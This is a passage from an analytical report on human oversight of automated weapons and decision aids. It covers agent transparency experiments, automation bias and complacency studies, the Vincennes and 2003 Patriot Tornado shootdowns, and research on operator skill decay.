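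*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype display. Earlier simulator tests had shown experienced officers making errors much like those on Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing track as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of later information. Officers mostly judged a track by matching it to patterns they knew, which accounted for 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation. In another 12%, they constructed a story to explain what they saw.

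The designers chose not to automate the judgement, and used data the ship's systems already held. They added an arrow showing whether a track was climbing, level or descending, and a side view of its altitude and distance over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions it required. This panel would show the contrary evidence to a crew convinced that a track is an F-14.

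The test used an earlier version of the display. Eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, ran two simulated peacekeeping missions with it and two without. At set moments the experimenters asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Early and midway through a mission, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks with the display than without it. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious.

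The teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less basic data by voice, and fewer of their clarifying questions concerned altitude, speed or identity. It is much less clear whether they would have spared an airliner, because the evidence on that point consists of the officers' own high ratings of the panel of evidence. Morrison and colleagues also could not separate the effects of the display's parts, so the effect of an altitude arrow alone is unknown. Still, the test is good evidence that rearranging information a ship already has can improve a crew's grasp of events.

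### Showing what the system is doing, why, and what it expects

The TADMUS display made the outside world easier to understand. When a machine recommends or chooses actions, the operator also needs to understand the machine. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted Endsley's three levels for this purpose. An *agent* here is software that pursues goals with some independence, and its *transparency* is how well the interface lets an operator understand its intentions, performance, plans and reasoning.

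At level 1 of their model, the interface shows what the agent is doing and planning. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds what it expects to happen. Iriarte (2018), in *Human/AI collaborations improve via Army Research Laboratory program*, includes the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in level 3. On an air-defence console, level 1 might show that the system has classed a track as a missile and will engage it. Level 2 would show that it based the classification on the track's speed, trajectory and lack of a transponder reply. Level 3 would give the expected time of launch, the chance of a hit and the chance that the classification is wrong.

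*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) is the best-known test of the model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered two plans, a first choice and a fallback. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because the agent had not taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants therefore had to judge each time whether to follow the agent's advice.

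As transparency increased, participants made better decisions without taking longer or having a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable. The lack of any increase in time or workload was more surprising than the better decisions, because earlier studies had found that transparency improved decisions but required more time and effort.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret. *Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, and this agent was wrong equally often at every level. Trusting an agent more when it is no more reliable isn't an improvement in itself. Behaviour is better evidence of calibration, and in this experiment people got better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. The same caution applies when Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that operators across several studies perceived more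 transparent agents as more trustworthy. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) makes the more useful claim that participants calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased. It covered infantry working with a ground robot as well as operators managing several vehicles.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested another interface for unmanned vehicles and found that operators performed better when it showed uncertainty, but usability appeared to fall. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that showing uncertainty did not increase trust any further. Neither result is a reason to hide uncertainty, because an operator who learns that a system's output is uncertain should find the decision harder and should not trust the system more.

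All these experiments are about a decade old. Their agents made errors the experimenters had scripted, in simulated missions with a limited set of plans. The results support giving operators a machine's reasons, but they can't show how people respond to a system that writes fluent reasons for anything it recommends.

### When more information harms

The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude available throughout, so another source for it might not have saved the airliner. Every item added to a screen competes for attention with those already there. The officers who tested the TADMUS display found its text-heavy panels harder to use than its graphical ones, and the list of alerts the hardest.

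Extra information can also confuse a clear situation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants steered a convoy of vehicles using an agent's route advice. They were less inclined to accept the advice unexamined when the agent gave its reasons. When the experimenters added ambiguous information, that benefit disappeared and trust became less well calibrated. People who could not resolve the ambiguity apparently went back to relying on the agent.

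An explanation can also persuade without informing. The air-threat adviser on Vincennes named several things that had influenced his judgement: intelligence had warned of an attack around 4 July, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, an Iranian patrol aircraft was in a position to guide an attack, and the ship was in a gunfight. All of this was true, but it would have been true whether the contact was a fighter or an airliner. A reason supports a classification only to the extent that it is more likely to hold if the classification is right than if it is wrong. A long list of reasons that fit both cases equally well makes the operator more confident without making the classification any more likely to be correct.

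When a language model explains a recommendation, it generates text that may not describe how it arrived at that recommendation. The explanation can be convincing just because it is well written, so a reviewer still needs independent evidence about the target.

Confidence figures look like a remedy, since they tell the operator how far to rely on each output. They help only if they are right where the weapon operates. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. If half the aircraft in its test set are hostile, the share of flagged tracks that really are hostile is

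$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.50}{0.90 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.50} \approx 95\%$$

Now put the same classifier beside a busy air corridor, where 1 aircraft in 100 is hostile:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

The software performs equally well in both places, but if the console still showed "95%" beside the corridor, the operator would be encouraged to fire at tracks that are mostly civilian. Even an attentive, well-trained operator who relied on that figure would trust the machine far too much. The figure has to be shown with the conditions under which it was measured.

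### Trials with battle managers

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers work with AI tools from commercial developers. Battle managers are the officers who match aircraft and weapons to targets across a large area. After the first experiment, Colonel Christopher Cannon said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality", according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025).

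The second sprint was held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. The machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone, according to *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025). A third sprint brought in Canada and the United Kingdom. The US Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that drawing up courses of action by hand had taken minutes or tens of minutes, while the software needed tens of seconds. Henley (2026) describes a later sprint with a crew led by a member of the Space Force, and again stresses a faster "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

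These results come from the Air Force, which wants the tools. A team responsible for developing its new battle-management system led the second sprint, with the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing as a partner, and Henley wrote about it for the wing that trains command-and-control crews. The human-performance researchers have relevant expertise, but they belong to the same service, and the results were announced rather than published as an experiment whose methods others could criticise. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports in its headline that some of the output was invented.

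Speed and the number of options measure the software's output, not the officer's awareness. Thirty times more options may help a commander who would have overlooked the best one, but they also give the officer thirty times as much to check, and checking each option properly uses up the time saved. In the 1999 experiment, people and a machine did worse at generating options together than either did alone, which is a reason to test the combination and not just the software.

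In a trial that followed the older methods, researchers would mix faulty recommendations with good ones, as Mercado and colleagues did, and count how many the officers rejected. They would stop the exercise without warning and ask the officers what assumptions about friendly forces and nearby civilians each recommendation relied on. They would also switch the software off midway and measure how long the officers needed to resume work without it.

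## Automation complacency and automation bias

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its chance of error warrants. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice instead of weighing the evidence oneself. Either can lead an officer to accept a faulty recommendation. Suppose a Patriot console labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. A crew that has time to check the track's speed and height but doesn't is complacent. A crew that checks, sees figures that don't fit a missile, and fires because of the label shows automation bias.

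Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. In an *error of omission*, the person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. Bias and complacency overlap in errors of omission, because someone who relies on the machine to keep watch will usually miss whatever it misses.

Vigilance decline, the fading of attention over a watch, is different from complacency. It affects even people who have no automation, such as a lookout scanning an empty sea, but automation can bring it on by leaving people with little to do except wait for a rare fault. Researchers have observed it in train drivers, staff who monitor industrial plants and analysts who look for network intrusions. A general who asked Hawley's team for help after the 2003 shootdowns described air-defence duty as almost a full day of boredom followed by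 a minute of panic. Shorter watches would solve only part of the problem, because an operator can be complacent even at the start of a shift.

Poorly calibrated trust often causes complacency, but an operator who distrusts a system can still fail to check it because other tasks are more pressing.

### The founding experiments

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants, who were not pilots, did three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel, and watched gauges for malfunctions that an automated system was supposed to correct. When the automation missed a malfunction, the participant had to detect it.

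The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either about 88% or about 56%, and alternated between those two rates every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant automation detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for the others. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman and colleagues then gave people the gauges as their only task. Detection became very efficient, and it no longer mattered whether the automation was steady. Fading attention therefore can't fully explain the first result, because watching only gauges is at least as dull as watching them alongside other work. Participants with other work seem to have shifted their attention to it once the automation looked predictable.

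A weapons crew also has other work, including radio traffic, reports and equipment checks. But the laboratory automation failed every few minutes, whereas a missile crew may serve for years without seeing a dangerous misclassification. The crew has much less reason to keep monitoring the automation, so the experiment may underestimate complacency in real crews.

To study automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated mission in an experiment published in 1999. Some students had only gauges, while others also had an aid that told them when something needed a response. The students knew the aid was not perfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted,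 students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Professional airline pilots made the same errors in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The pilots saw a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, and nearly all of them shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, much as the crew of USS Vincennes remembered a descent that had not happened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

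### More automation, better routine and worse failures

The degree of automation also affects what happens when the machine fails. Researchers pooled 18 experiments, including both of Endsley's from the 1990s, and ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated. They measured how closely people's results followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| As the degree of automation rose | Average correlation |
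|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take the task back | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24, just short of statistical significance |

The more a task is automated, the more performance tends to suffer when the automation fails, a pattern researchers have compared to taller trees falling further. This harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what they should do. On a weapons console, that would mean going from labelling a track to recommending that the crew engage it.

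Critics doubt that results from simple tasks predict how people behave in complex workplaces. The correlations are also moderate, and the effects in individual experiments ranged from strong to nonexistent. In another pair of experiments, on supervisory control, complacency and bias appeared at every degree of automation the researchers tested, so a lower degree of automation does not remove the risk.

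### Targeting aids

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Engineers studying its control interface tested a simple mock-up of an aid for choosing which missile to send to a new target. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the engineers saw a potential for automation bias. In a separate test, people planned Tomahawk strikes by matching missiles to missions. Under time pressure they used the automation significantly more often, but they did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

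In a simulation of one person supervising several unmanned aircraft, participants worked in much the same way at every level of automation when there was little to do. Those with the most automated version, which acted unless they vetoed it, showed signs of automation bias. Participants who received explicit recommendations and could also negotiate delays in reaching targets became preoccupied with perfecting the overall schedule. They treated uncertain information much like certain information unless the display showed the difference.

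These tests are close to weapons use in subject matter and include the time pressure that the classic experiments lacked. But nobody's life depended on the outcome, and the aids were prototypes that were new to the participants. The tests can show that a design encourages bias, but not how often a trained crew would make the same mistake in combat.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested advice about friend and foe in a much larger survey experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary by looking at features such as the shape of its tail. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was covered and they had 10 or 7 seconds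 to answer.

After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. This one-line description was all participants knew about the adviser's accuracy. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

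Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. With an AI adviser, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the range and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and more knowledge corrects this.

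The curve shows how often people changed their answers, and a change can be an improvement. On average, participants got 2.65 of their five practice aircraft right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser, so some of the apparent bias may have been justified doubt about their own ability. An operator who can recognise aircraft has less reason to defer.

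Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier AI rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%, but the AI's advice was correct in about half of those rounds. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in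 testing, while the public made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may account for the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the statistical model, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. That counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets, though other parts of their training might have.

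The cadets' stake in the experiment was a bonus worth 0.1% of a course mark, given for finishing the survey. They were future officers, and few if any had operated a weapon of this kind. A missile crew deals with moving tracks, orders and threats to itself, and has often seen its system give the right answer hundreds of times. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Ten rounds with an unfamiliar adviser are too few to build such confidence. The 8.3% is therefore encouraging about cadets' judgement but a poor estimate for a crew in its sixth month of uneventful watches. The experiment also could not measure omissions.

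### When agreeing is right and when it is not

The air-corridor example showed that most of a classifier's alerts can be false where hostile aircraft are rare, so the danger of agreeing with a machine depends on how common hostile aircraft are. The table shows results for a classifier that catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It compares 10,000 tracks in quiet airspace, where 10 are hostile, with 10,000 during a large attack, where 500 are. The last two rows add an operator who checks every alert against other evidence, correctly rejecting 80% of the false alerts and wrongly rejecting 5% of the real ones.

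| | 10 hostile tracks | 500 hostile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9.9 | 495 |
| False alerts | 50 | 47.5 |
| Chance that an alert is real | about 1 in 6 | about 9 in 10 |
| Harmless tracks that the check saves | 40 | 38 |
| Hostile tracks that the check lets through | 0.5 | 25 |

An operator who agrees with every alert is usually right during an attack but usually wrong in quiet airspace, where the same habit can be lethal. Nothing on the screen shows the operator when agreeing has stopped being safe.

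Agreeing with everything is only relatively safe during the attack. An operator who does so still fires at 47 or 48 tracks that are not hostile, about as many as in quiet airspace, but also stops 495 attackers instead of 10. Checking lets 25 hostile tracks through during the attack, more than in quiet airspace, and a commander has to decide whether sparing 38 harmless ones justifies that.

Exercises can lead operators to trust a system too much. An exercise has to keep its crew busy, so it may contain far more threats than a normal day. A crew that trains under these conditions learns that the system is nearly always correct, then deploys where threats are much rarer. CSET names users' misunderstanding of what a system can and cannot do as a significant contributor to harm, and a crew can have this misunderstanding even if it knows the classifier's error rates.

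### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, killing its two crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the British Ministry of Defence's summary of an RAF board of inquiry, the battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions.

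That label marked a friendly aircraft as a threat to the battery. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

Several faults had to coincide. One was that the Tornado's *identification friend or foe* equipment, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, did not respond. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. Like the missile crew, the airmen were relying on equipment that did not indicate its error.

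The Patriot's software also used "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles (quoted in The Register, 2004). The criteria covered the many types that exist around the world, although a much narrower set would have covered those Iraq was known to have. A descending aircraft that did not identify itself could meet the criteria. The battery was operating on its own because its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace and little information with which to check the software's classification.

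The crew also followed its training. The Ministry of Defence summary says that Patriot crews were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's largely automatic operation, and its operators' training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for the war they were in. Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every attack. This ratio is more extreme than the one in the left-hand column above. The board observed that with so many chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone.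 It recommended more operator involvement and control.

Hawley's group at the Army Research Laboratory, which focused on the human side, similarly found that crews, and the Army as a whole, had trusted the automation uncritically, even though prewar tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The group urged the Army to rethink the operators' role and to train them for expertise instead of drilling them in routines.

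Whether the crew showed automation bias is less clear than these findings suggest. A person controlled the launch and accepted a wrong classification, which fits the definition of an error of commission. But bias also requires that the person could have weighed other evidence, and this crew had only a minute to decide, with poor communications and no reply from the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is an organisational decision, not the individual operator's bias. On that view, much of the bias was already in the Army's doctrine. Horowitz and Kahn likewise attribute the Patriot accidents of 2003 partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. Selecting more sceptical operators would not have changed the classification criteria or supplied the missing equipment.

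### Is it rational to check a reliable machine less?

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers treating a missed failure as proof of complacency. When a person has several things to watch, it makes sense to look less often at the one that rarely fails, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does fail. To prove complacency, researchers must work out how often the person should have looked and then show that the person looked less often.

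A simple rule makes the point. Checking an alert is worthwhile if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the alert is false, $d$ is the chance that a check would reveal this, $L$ is the harm from acting on a false alert, and $c$ is the cost of the check, including time taken from other tracks. With the classifier above, $p$ is about 0.83 in quiet airspace and 0.09 during the large attack. If everything else stays the same, a check is worth more than nine times as much in quiet airspace. An operator who checks less during the attack may be behaving exactly as the rule requires.

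The objection weakens the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that people missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but they did not establish how often an ideal participant would have looked at the gauges. Participants may have missed some of those failures because doing the other two jobs well left them less time to check the gauges.

The argument that operators are reasonably saving effort works less well for automation bias. The students in Skitka's experiment had the correct readings in front of them and knew they were correct. Later experiments recorded which readings people consulted before they followed wrong advice. Some had skipped part of the check, which might have been a reasonable saving of effort. Others looked at the contradictory information and discounted it, or didn't take it in. People in the last group had already spent the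 time a check requires, so saving effort can't explain their mistake.

A weapons operator would also struggle to follow the rule. Nobody can observe $p$ directly, and it changes with the traffic and the enemy's plans. A long run without errors may mean that the system is excellent, or that it has not yet faced a difficult case. $L$ also includes the deaths of people who have no say in how the operator divides attention. If the workload makes it sensible to check less, the people who set that workload have decided that operators will check less, and they should be able to defend that decision.

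### Trusting the machine too little

Operators can also rely on a system less than its reliability justifies, which researchers call *disuse*. False alarms are the usual cause. Designers often make an alarm sensitive so that it misses nothing, without considering how rare real threats are. In the quiet airspace described above, five out of six alerts are false even though the classifier makes few errors. After some weeks of this, a crew may start to dismiss alerts as nuisances and eventually dismiss a real one.

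The possibility of blame also discourages operators from firing. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An operator who shoots down a friendly aircraft faces an inquiry, while one who hesitates as a missile gets through can more easily blame the attacker. After a widely reported shootdown, holding fire may seem safer for an operator's career.

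There is little experimental evidence on under-trust in weapons-related settings. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures would make under-trust far more common than automation bias, but they are probably too high. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets are about as many as one would expect for all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, not only those in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. In most of the supposed rejections, the cadet had therefore probably already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

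They also describe the Vincennes shootdown as a case of under-trust, in which the crew rejected Aegis's identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Pentagon's investigation does not support that version, since the "F-14" label came from the crew. The crew did neglect accurate data from a machine, but it did not overrule a machine's identification of the aircraft.

Under-trust does the most harm in a saturation attack, when an enemy fires more missiles at once than the defenders can deal with one by one. Suppose 20 tracks that the system has classed as missiles will arrive within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to review each. The operator can review 12. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire at the other 8 because the operator has no time to approve those engagements. If nine in ten alerts are real, about 7 missiles get through. Letting the system fire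 at all 8 without approval would result in less than one wrong engagement on average.

Armed forces therefore can't simply tell operators to be suspicious. One compromise is to let the system act by itself against ballistic missiles but require a person's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. Patriot crews worked roughly this way in 2003. But this approach relies on the system to classify tracks correctly first, and it had classified the Tornado as a missile.

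## Skill decay among operators who mostly watch

Requiring a person's approval before the system fires on a possible aircraft helps only if that person can still tell an aircraft from a missile. After months of watching, an attentive operator may rightly doubt the system's label but have had too little practice to choose a better one.

"Deskilling" can mean several things. *Skill decay* is the loss of a trained skill over a period without practice, and practice can restore it. An operator who arrived after the software took over a task may never have learned the skill, and needs teaching from the beginning. Judgment can also weaken in someone who works every day, if the machine's answer always arrives before they have formed their own. That operator may still pass every drill, because most drills don't require judgment.

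### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem for industrial plants, where computers were taking over from people who had run the process by hand. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
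2. Taking over requires skill in handling the controls and in working out what is wrong. Both kinds of skill depend on use.
3. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job then demands more skill than normal.
4. Good decisions also depend on a feel for what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to develop. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it.
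5. Watching does not replace this practice, and people are bad at it. Even a highly motivated person can't attend well for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

Automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already running the process could do well. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most operator training.

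Her example for the second premise shows why a half-remembered skill is dangerous. An experienced plant operator moves the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. He then can't easily tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from his own clumsy control.

Bainbridge also describes a problem that practice can't remove. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. A missile crew, for example, can't recalculate the classification of a track, but it can ask whether an enemy missile is plausible at that place and time.

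She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Ballistic missile defence had no earlier generation of manual operators, because nobody has ever intercepted a ballistic missile under manual control.

The argument is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies of industrial plants and cockpits. Its weak point is that Bainbridge doesn't say how quickly unused skills deteriorate. If a skill lasts three years without practice, its decay would cause little trouble in a force that retrains its operators every year.

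### How fast trained skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from about 50 publications. In the typical experiment, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a gap without practice. The table gives the average change in score, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a change of −1 means that the average person did about as well after the gap as someone at the 16th percentile did just after training.

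| Gap without practice | Number of results | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Losses are large within the first week, but after that they don't rise steadily with time. The table shows more forgetting after two weeks than after a year, probably because the experiments used different tasks. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratories. The table is therefore good evidence that skills fade, but it can't be used to predict what an operator will remember after six months of quiet watches.

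Performance on cognitive tasks fell by 1.15 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Performance fell by 1.00 when measured by accuracy but only 0.32 when measured by speed. Judging whether a track is an airliner is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so it has both of the features associated with greater loss.

Results for fixed procedures, such as a start-up checklist, are less consistent. Arthur and colleagues were surprised to find that people retained them better than continuous tasks such as tracking or problem solving, because earlier reviews had reported the opposite. They suspected that people retained the continuous tasks in their sample less well because so many were cognitive. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in fixed procedures. In both studies, greater cognitive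 demands went with greater loss.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on far more data, 1,344 effects from 457 reports, and covers procedural skills that involve some movement. It treats the gap as continuous, which avoids the jumps between rows in the table above. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator could therefore still be quick at the console while making many more mistakes.

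The 2025 review also warns researchers to separate what people retain from what they relearn during the retest. This matters particularly for weapons because a missile crew may have only one attempt, and someone who recovers a skill on the third attempt may still get a respectable average score.

### The Army's forgetting score

A battery commander can't use averages across hundreds of tasks to decide which drill to repeat. Rose, Radtke and colleagues (1985), in *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention*, gave US Army trainers a way to estimate how quickly soldiers will forget a particular task, using ten questions about it. Each answer earns points, and a lower total means soldiers will forget the task sooner.

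The table scores two invented tasks. The first is an eight-step console drill, done from memory, to bring a launcher to a specified state. The second is recognising an aircraft type from memory under a tight time limit.

| Question | Console drill | Points | Recognising an aircraft | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a job aid, such as printed instructions? | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| How many steps? | Six to ten | 12 | One | 25 |
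| Must the steps follow a set order? | All of them | 5 | Does not apply | – |
| Do the steps show whether you are doing it right? | Only a few | 11 | Does not apply | – |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, fairly easy to meet | 35 | Yes, difficult to meet | 0 |
| How much thinking? | Simple | 28 | Complex | 3 |
| How many facts to memorise? | One to three | 18 | More than eight | 0 |
| How hard are the facts? | Not hard | 31 | Somewhat hard | 12 |
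| How much manual skill? | A little | 0 | None | 2 |
| **Total** | | **140** | | **42** |

The missing tenth question is about the quality of the job aid, and trainers skip it if there is no job aid. For an ordinary drill with a score of 140, the manual predicts that 36% of soldiers in a unit could still do it correctly 16 weeks after they last did so. Recognising an aircraft scores far lower, so the method predicts that soldiers would lose that ability sooner.

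An excellent printed guide would raise the console drill's score to 174 points, because the operator would no longer need to remember the steps or the facts. It would raise recognition more, from 42 to 116, but that is still below the console drill's score without a guide. The estimate for recognition may also be too high, because an operator under a tight time limit has little chance to consult a guide and, according to the manual, job aids generally help less with higher thought processes than with rote memory.

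Rose and colleagues based the method on field tests of Army troops, so it is more relevant here than most laboratory work. But it is more than forty years old, and it estimates the share of a unit that can do a task, not whether a particular soldier can. Trainers following the manual also rate each task as the Army tests it, not as soldiers would perform it in an operation, where an attack may leave them much less time.

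### Airline pilots by hand

Pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep working, so their skills may fade differently from those of people who stop altogether. Researchers examined this in 2014 with 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The 16 pilots still flew well by hand. With the autopilot off, and without the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, they strayed off course on only 1 of 48 assigned legs while arriving at the airport. Only 2 of them said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

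The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of the job. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, keep track of their position and decide what came next. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this, but none still practised it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted. Nearly all could still tune and fly to a beacon, so their difficulty was with managing the navigation rather than operating the equipment.

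The researchers also introduced faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the faults. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. A missile crew could fail similarly if it noticed that a track looked odd but did not look for other evidence.

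These results resemble those of an earlier experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their control skills lasted, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

The 2014 study has no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft, and no comparison group. Its evidence of skill loss depends on the pilots' accounts of their early training, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. The researchers also told each pilot's copilot not to point out problems, though a real colleague would.

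Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose minds wandered more often. The researchers took this as a sign that following the automation closely may preserve skill, but weaker pilots' minds may simply be more prone to wander. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because they rehearsed only a few familiar faults. These findings may not apply to weapons operators, who, unlike airline pilots, face an enemy and may have to decide whom a machine can kill.

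### Working with AI every day

Some of the most discussed recent evidence comes from endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspected growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

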